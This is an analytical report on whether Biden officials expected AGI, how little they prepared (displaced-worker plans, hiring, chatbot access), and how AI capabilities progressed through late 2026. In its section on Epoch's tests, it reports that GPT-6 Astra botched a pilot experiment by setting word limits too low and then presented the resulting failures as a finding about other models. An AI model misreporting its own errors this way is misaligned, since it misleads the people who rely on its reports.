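Biden had ordered something close to what Klein wanted. His October 2023 order, published in the Federal Register (2023), gave the labor secretary 180 days to report on how well agencies could support workers displaced by AI and on options for strengthening that support, including possible legislation.

A year later, the White House announced that agencies had completed on schedule every action due so far, more than a hundred in all. Its list of achievements for workers includes principles for employers, guidance on labor law and resources on discrimination in hiring, but not the report on displaced workers. Buchanan didn't mention that report to Klein either, although it would have been an obvious reply. If the Labor Department finished the report, it doesn't seem to have had much influence.

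The same order called for a study by the Council of Economic Advisers, the president's in-house economists. In March 2024 they told Biden that roughly 10% of American workers had jobs highly vulnerable to AI, according to Axios' *10% of workers are vulnerable to AI, advisers tell Biden* (2024). They explained their method more fully that July in *Potential Labor Market Impacts of Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

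They used a Labor Department database that rates how important 41 activities are to each occupation, and they judged 16 of those activities to be highly exposed to AI. They put the ratings on a common scale, on which 0 is the average across occupations and 1 is one standard deviation above it. An occupation's exposure is then:

exposure = average rating of the 16 exposed activities − average rating of the other 25

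An occupation that averages 0.6 on the exposed activities and −0.2 on the rest would score 0.8. The economists then looked at how difficult the exposed activities were in each job. They classified workers as potentially vulnerable if their exposure was high and the difficulty was low, because they assumed that harder versions of a task would cost more to automate with AI.

The paper found that vulnerable occupations, those exposed to AI with less difficult work, were already growing more slowly than exposed occupations with more difficult work. But it couldn't separate the effects of AI from those of earlier computers, and it warned of "vast uncertainty" about how the technology would develop.

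The economists' assumption about difficulty was reasonable for the AI of 2024, but difficulty would protect workers much less from the systems Buchanan expected. If he was right, 10% was probably far too low. Klein was a little harsh about the quality of the thinking, since the economists had considered changes to the safety net, including more help for displaced workers. But they were preparing for much less powerful AI than Buchanan expected.

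### Chatbots at work

Klein asked whether officials had at least used Anthropic's Claude to list options. Buchanan said they definitely hadn't, because of the obstacles to using AI in government. Klein called this "slightly damning".

Sullivan had a similar exchange on The Cognitive Revolution. Labenz had heard from White House staff that they had no ChatGPT at work, and that people ran research queries at home and tried to memorize the results. His account is secondhand, but Sullivan accepted there was a "disconnect". He said he had used AI tools much less often as national security advisor than he did at the time of the interview, even though he had worked on AI every day in that job. He blamed the government's slow culture and legal problems, particularly with classified computers. He also said that nobody can govern AI effectively without using it effectively.

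Other parts of the government had similar trouble. The White House's AI and Tech Talent Task Force surveyed 161 employees at 36 agencies for its 2024 report to Biden, *Increasing AI Capacity Across the Federal Government*. More than half had no access to generative AI tools at work or didn't know of any. About half lacked the data, software or computing power to build or test AI. The survey was small, but its findings fit what Buchanan and Sullivan remember.

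Agencies gained access to ChatGPT and Claude in 2025, according to Quartz, and Trump's AI plan that year called for every federal employee whose work could benefit from such tools to have them. So the obstacles could be overcome, although the tools had also improved by then.

Failing to take an easy precaution is better evidence of what officials believed than taking one. The downsides of letting staff use a chatbot for unclassified work are very small compared with those of being unprepared for AGI, so officials who didn't allow it either thought powerful AI was extremely unlikely or were stopped by something other than their beliefs. The second is almost certainly true of Buchanan, since he thought something like AGI was quite likely and says it was his job to push the government to use AI.

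### How many people the government hired

The official counts of AI hires are much lower than the figure of a thousand or more that Buchanan gave ChinaTalk for 2023 and 2024. They cover hires from October 30, 2023, when Biden's order started what the White House called an AI talent surge. The task force gave the first count in April 2024, and the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024) updated it that July.

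| Date | Total hires reported | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March 31, 2024 | More than 172 | AI and Tech Talent Task Force |
| July 26, 2024 | More than 200 | White House |
| October 30, 2024 | More than 250 | White House |

Buchanan's figure covers two full years and these counts cover only one. But 250 hires a year would come to about 500 over two years, and hiring was probably slower before the surge began. The task force already used a broad definition that included lawyers, sociologists and recruiters who worked on AI.

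Defense Department hiring could explain the difference. The task force left the department out of the agencies' hiring plans and noted separately that the department intended to hire more than 2,500 AI and related staff by fiscal year 2024, and more than 9,000 by 2025. If Buchanan included the Pentagon, a thousand is plausible, though these were plans, not completed hires. His figure was probably too high if he meant only the civilian surge.

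Hiring also seems to have slowed. If the counts are comparable, the government hired about 34 people a month in the first five months and about 11 a month in the next seven. But Buchanan said in April 2024 that the government had been "flooded with applications" from very good people who knew they would earn less, according to Axios' *AI executive order hits 6-month mark* (2024). Agencies planned to hire more than 500 people by the fall of 2025 and told the task force they needed over 350 beyond that.

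Money was one obstacle, and the White House didn't ask for much. Biden's budget request for fiscal 2025 included $70 million for agencies to use AI responsibly and set up chief AI officers, and $20 million for AI and technology staff at the U.S. Digital Service, a White House technology team. Biden could have asked for more, though Congress might have refused.

Officials carried out the instructions they had. GAO's *Agencies Are Implementing Management and Personnel Requirements* (2024) found that agencies had fully implemented all 13 requirements it checked from the order, such as setting up the task force and the White House AI Council. But agency staff did this work in addition to their existing duties. "We didn't take things off their plate," Buchanan told Axios. That suggests the White House considered AI a real priority but wasn't willing to give up much else for it.

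### Does inaction show disbelief?

Timothy B. Lee, who used to work for Klein, responded to the interview in an Understanding AI article titled "Nobody knows what to do about AGI". In the subtitle, he asked what it would mean for policymakers to take AGI seriously. If nobody has a good answer, an official may do little about AGI and still believe it is close.

A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming* argued that the government clearly "hasn't a clue", because a government that understood what the AI companies were saying would nationalize them or ban the technology. The commenter was very skeptical that AGI was about to arrive, but thought that everyone should put at least a 10% chance on superintelligence by 2028 and that this was enough to justify drastic action.

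This reasoning makes sense for a small chance of disaster, but it is a poor guide to what officials believed. Buchanan had predicted something like AGI, which is much less than superintelligence. He could also have thought nationalization would make things worse by slowing American companies while Chinese ones caught up. A president also needs legal authority to take over an industry. In 1952, during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that Harry Truman could not seize steel mills without authority from Congress.

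The commenter's argument is stronger when applied to the lack of modest preparations, because an official who doubts that nationalization would help could still want a plan for unemployed marketing graduates.

### Why they didn't do more

Officials' belief may have been weak. Sullivan called powerful AI a "distinct possibility", which might mean a probability of 10%, and the small budget request is consistent with that estimate. But at least some officials were willing to accept the large drawbacks of the chip controls. And even a 10% probability would have been enough to justify a contingency plan for jobs.

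The belief may also have come late. Buchanan told Klein that the trend was clearer in 2025 than in 2023 and 2024, and he told ChinaTalk that the technology "wasn't there" in those years for agencies to reorganize around it. Biden signed the Memorandum less than three months before he left office. A late change in belief would help explain the slow start on military use, but Buchanan had been convinced since 2020 that more computing power would keep making AI better. Biden also asked for the report on displaced workers in October 2023, so the White House had recognized that problem by then.

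A lack of power explains more of the administration's inaction. The administration was boldest where existing law gave it authority, as with export controls and the reporting rules, and did least where it needed Congress. Sullivan told The Cognitive Revolution that Congress tends to act on complicated subjects only after a real-world event such as a terrorist attack or job losses in key industries. He also thought workers would need better social insurance than the country offered. But a lack of power can't explain why he and Buchanan had so few proposals for Congress, and it only partly explains why White House staff couldn't use a chatbot on their computers.

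The best explanation is that only a few people held the belief strongly, and most of them worked on chips and national security. They got their way on export controls, where Sullivan backed them and their technical knowledge was rare. The economists who studied jobs modeled AI on earlier technologies, and the officials who approved software followed their own rules. Bruce Reed, who oversaw AI policy across the government, was probably in the best position to make the AI specialists and the economists compare their assumptions, but the July 2024 study shows little sign of such a comparison.

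## Whether the expectation was well founded

How harshly to judge the officials for preparing so little depends partly on whether they had good reason to expect powerful AI soon. The evidence changed a lot while they were in office and has changed even more since.

### What officials could see in 2023 and 2024

When Biden signed his AI order in October 2023, the best public model was GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that March. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored around the top 10% on a simulated bar exam, while its predecessor scored around the bottom 10%. The researcher Eric Martínez later argued that the top 10% figure was too high, because it compared GPT-4 with people who took the exam in February, many of whom had failed it before.

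Exam questions are also short and have known answers, so they don't test whether a model can carry out a long piece of work. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues at METR (2025) proposed a better measure, the 50% time horizon. They timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then found the length of task that a model completes half the time. By METR's estimates, GPT-4's horizon was four or five minutes. But the team published its method on March 19, 2025, two months after Biden left office and two weeks after Buchanan's interview with Klein, so officials had no such estimate.

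The evidence got much stronger in Biden's last months. OpenAI released a preview of its first reasoning model, o1, six weeks before he signed the Memorandum, and announced o3 a month before he left office. It published these scores:

| Test | o1 | o3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AIME, a high school mathematics competition | 83% | 97% |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science questions | 78% | 88% |
| SWE-bench Verified, real software problems | 49% | 72% |

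GPT-4o, OpenAI's May 2024 model, had solved only about 12% of the AIME problems. OpenAI also reported that o3 solved 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems on which no earlier model had scored above 2%. That score deserved some suspicion because OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had access to most of the problems. The public version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch AI tested it in April 2025.

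The government's own tests gave less dramatic results. In December 2024, the AI Safety Institute reported that o1 had solved 18 of 40 public hacking challenges (45%), compared with 14 (35%) for the best earlier model it had tested. This was steady progress but little evidence that AGI was close.

There was also some evidence of a slowdown. In November 2024, several news outlets reported that OpenAI and its rivals were getting smaller gains from larger models. OpenAI's later loss figures suggest that the reports were right about its pretraining, but o1 and o3 had already pointed to another way to improve models.

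The officials who designed the 2022 chip controls had seen none of this, and those who drafted the 2023 order had seen only GPT-4. Biden's team could read o3's scores by the time it issued the diffusion rule and the data center order.

### What experts expected

In October 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. They asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined answer was a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. In a similar survey a year earlier, the 50% date was 2060.

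These dates were unreliable. When Grace and colleagues asked about automating every occupation instead of every task, the 50% date moved from 2047 to 2116. The two questions mean nearly the same thing, so the gap suggests that many of the researchers hadn't thought very hard about either.

Company leaders generally expected powerful AI sooner. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote in October 2024 that it could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, doubted that language models would ever reach human-level intelligence.

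Sullivan's claim that powerful AI was "a distinct possibility" is well within this range. The researchers gave a 10% chance of reaching a much more demanding milestone than powerful AI by 2027, and a national security advisor should plan for a 10% chance of something that important.

In 2023, GPT-4 and the scaling laws showed that AI was improving quickly, but they would not have been enough to support Buchanan's forecast that powerful AI was "quite likely" by January 2029. By March 2025, after OpenAI had announced o3, the forecast was defensible, though still bolder than what most researchers outside AI companies had said.

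### The case in 2025 that the belief had failed

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and many people found it disappointing. Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser under Trump, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong," as Transformer reports. Eric Schmidt and Selina Xu wrote in the *New York Times* that month that scientists had found no clear path to superhuman intelligence. They worried that the United States would fall behind China by neglecting the AI it already had.

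Henry Farrell took their article as a sign that an outlook was collapsing. He wrote in Programmable Mutter that a year earlier America had seemed to have a coherent view linking its ideas about AI to its ideas about its own power, and that both were now "crumbling." China had shown that it could put pressure on the United States by restricting rare earths, and Schmidt, who had done much to spread the expectation of AGI, was backing away from it.

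Krishnan's verdict came much too early, only five months into the almost four years that Buchanan's forecast covered. Schmidt and Xu made a more careful claim, since they called the date uncertain, and Sullivan would have agreed that it was. Farrell's point about rare earths matters for American strategy, but China's control of minerals is not evidence of how soon AGI will arrive.

The sceptics had some evidence on their side. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who takes short timelines seriously, had thought that time horizons might reach eight hours by August 2025. METR estimated GPT-5's time horizon at a little over two hours. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025), Greenblatt concluded that progress was probably somewhat faster than its historical rate, but without very large jumps, even though companies had greatly scaled up reinforcement learning.

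But his own figures fit a plateau poorly. Time horizons had historically doubled about every 210 days, and in 2025 they were doubling about every 135. People who had expected a leap were disappointed, even though the trend was speeding up. In January, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of about 131 days for models released since 2023.

### Progress on tasks that are easy to check

The trend has sped up further since then. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, which is more than three working days. In March 2025 the figure was about an hour. If horizons had kept doubling every seven months, the rate that Bloom and colleagues had found for 2019 to 2025, they would have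 reached only about seven hours by November 2026:

1 hour × 2^(20 ÷ 7) ≈ 7 hours

Buchanan's window closes 26 months after that November report. Two simple projections from 27 hours give:

| If horizons double every | Horizon in January 2029 | In working time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 months | About 350 hours | Nine weeks |
| 3.6 months | About 4,000 hours | Two years |

Nobody knows whether either rate will last, and a 50% chance of success is too low for many jobs. But even under the slower projection, AI could often do a couple of months of software work.

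Statisticians have found problems with the measure. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take a person 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes. A tenfold increase in time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Much of the growth between GPT-4 and early 2025 was in that easier range, so progress during Biden's last two years was probably less impressive than it looks from the raw numbers. The later rise from one hour to 27 hours was above that range.

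The exact horizons are also uncertain, because METR has to estimate how long the tasks take people. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in those estimates could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put the 27-hour figure anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The true trend could still be different if METR used more skilled people for the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

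The best AI score on Tier 4, the hardest part of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, was about 5% when Epoch AI launched it in July 2025. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI. Two months later Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He found it with the company's Claude model, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge guided the approach at first but said Claude pulled far ahead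 near the end.

This is a very strong example of AI sometimes exceeding human ability, as Buchanan expected. But a computer can check a proof, which makes it easy for developers to use reinforcement learning. Epoch AI warned that the acceleration it had found, mostly in programming and mathematics, might not extend to work that is harder to check.

### Progress on ordinary professional work

Epoch AI tested whether AI models could do its staff's work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave six models tasks such as planning research and designing graphics, then graded the results by the standards for human employees. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong and colleagues say similar work from a person would have been rejected or sent back for revision.

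GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their word limits so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite having many examples of Epoch's graphic style to copy. But it made basic charts so well that Epoch removed that task from the test and now partly automates it.

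*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models in November's round met the employee standard on any task. But the newer Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, a big improvement in a month, while GPT-6.2 Astra was still at 65%.

METR found a similar weakness when it asked models to design new tests of AI. Its researchers judged none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an *MIT Technology Review* article. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Some newer models have moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, so the gap may be closing here too.

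The writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that benchmarks give a badly misleading picture. He compares a projection based on benchmark scores with data on how OpenAI and Google employees actually use AI. According to the projection, the best models should complete 26.7-hour tasks 80% of the time. Naam says this length is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes).

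His comparison isn't entirely fair. The 26.7 hours is converted from a different index of ability, and some of the tasks employees gave their AI agents may have been impossible. He also had no comparable data from Anthropic, which may be ahead. But even if he is off by a factor of ten, there is a large gap between benchmarks and office work.

Demanding 80% reliability also makes a big difference. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents complete without help 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They fail 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of finished models. Such an agent might be very useful to an employee who can check its results, but a company would be unwise to replace the employee with it.

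### AI that speeds up AI research

AI that speeds up its own development would make Buchanan's date easier to reach, though his forecast didn't depend on it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had built an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose what to study and which results to pursue. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, ten months before Buchanan's window closes.

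METR has also studied AI progress within Anthropic. According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR's main conclusion is that AI capabilities at the company are advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI is probably responsible for most of the increase. If progress continued at twice the old rate, the 25 months left in Buchanan's window would bring about 50 months of progress at the old rate.

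Outsiders can't fully check this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. A separate METR experiment, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), gives some public support. It randomly assigned people to use either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 to speed up a program that adapts AI models. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. This was a pilot with a single task, so it's weak evidence about research in general.

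Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but didn't work on the assessment or see the redacted evidence. If anything close to that happened, Buchanan's forecast would have been far too cautious. But research requires planning experiments and judging results, so the weaknesses Epoch AI and METR found in those skills could slow the process.

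### The two claims against the record

By early December 2026, 21 months of Buchanan's window had passed and about 25 remained.

| What Buchanan expected | The record so far |
| --- | --- |
| "Extraordinarily capable" systems | Borne out |
| Remarkable breadth | Borne out |
| Sometimes better than people in almost any intellectual field | Borne out in mathematics and much of programming, but not in design or in judging arguments |
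| Able to do key parts of demanding jobs | Borne out for programmers and AI researchers |
| A system that the term AGI fits | Not yet by his own definition |

Claude helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, but the best public Claude model still falls short of Epoch's standard for its staff, so it is not yet AGI in the full sense of a system that can do almost any cognitive task a person can. Buchanan doubted that AGI in that sense would quite arrive within four years, so its absence after less than two is little evidence against his view. "Something like" AGI arguably exists already, partly because the phrase is so broad.

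Klein's version in the introduction was that AI would do basically anything at a computer better than most people within two to three years. That looks less likely to come true. Three years from the interview is March 2028, and Epoch's staff are still much better than the models at several parts of their jobs.

Sullivan's claim was weaker and so is easier to support. Powerful AI was plainly a real possibility, and would have been even if progress had stalled in 2025. The experts he cited in October 2024 who expected a plateau have been wrong about capabilities so far, but their view that most of the work would lie in applying existing systems looks more accurate. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argued that human and organizational change will determine the pace of AI's effects more than capability will, though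 they call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving rapidly.

Sullivan said in January 2025 that AI was going to transform the world, but it has not yet transformed the economy. The economist Jason Furman estimated in November 2026 that building data centers had raised American GDP by about 0.3%, and called the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large." AI could still transform the economy as companies learn to use what they have.

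### Why a correct forecast isn't enough

If everyone agrees by January 2029 that something like AGI exists, Buchanan's forecast will have been right, but that won't show whether it came from studying the evidence. Executives with products to sell were telling officials that powerful AI was coming soon, and an official who simply believed them would have made roughly the same forecast.

One outcome also doesn't settle which of two forecasts was better. Suppose one official put the chance of an event at 80% and another put it at 20%, and we considered both estimates equally credible beforehand. If the event happens, the odds are four to one that the first official had the better estimate. There is still a one-in-five chance that the second did and that the event was a fluke.

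It is fairer to judge Buchanan's forecast by whether events unfolded for the reasons he gave. His conviction came from the scaling laws, but OpenAI's models improved after GPT-4 largely through reinforcement learning, which his 2020 theory didn't include. Reinforcement learning also needs plenty of chips, and he made his forecast after o1 and o3, so he had already seen it work. But anyone who in 2021 had predicted AGI from the scaling laws alone would have needed some luck to be right.

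Sullivan's reasoning holds up better because he asked people who disagreed and did not treat the question as settled. Buchanan had good reasons to expect much more capable AI but much weaker reasons for his date. Nothing he told Klein explains why he expected something like AGI during Trump's term rather than five years after it.
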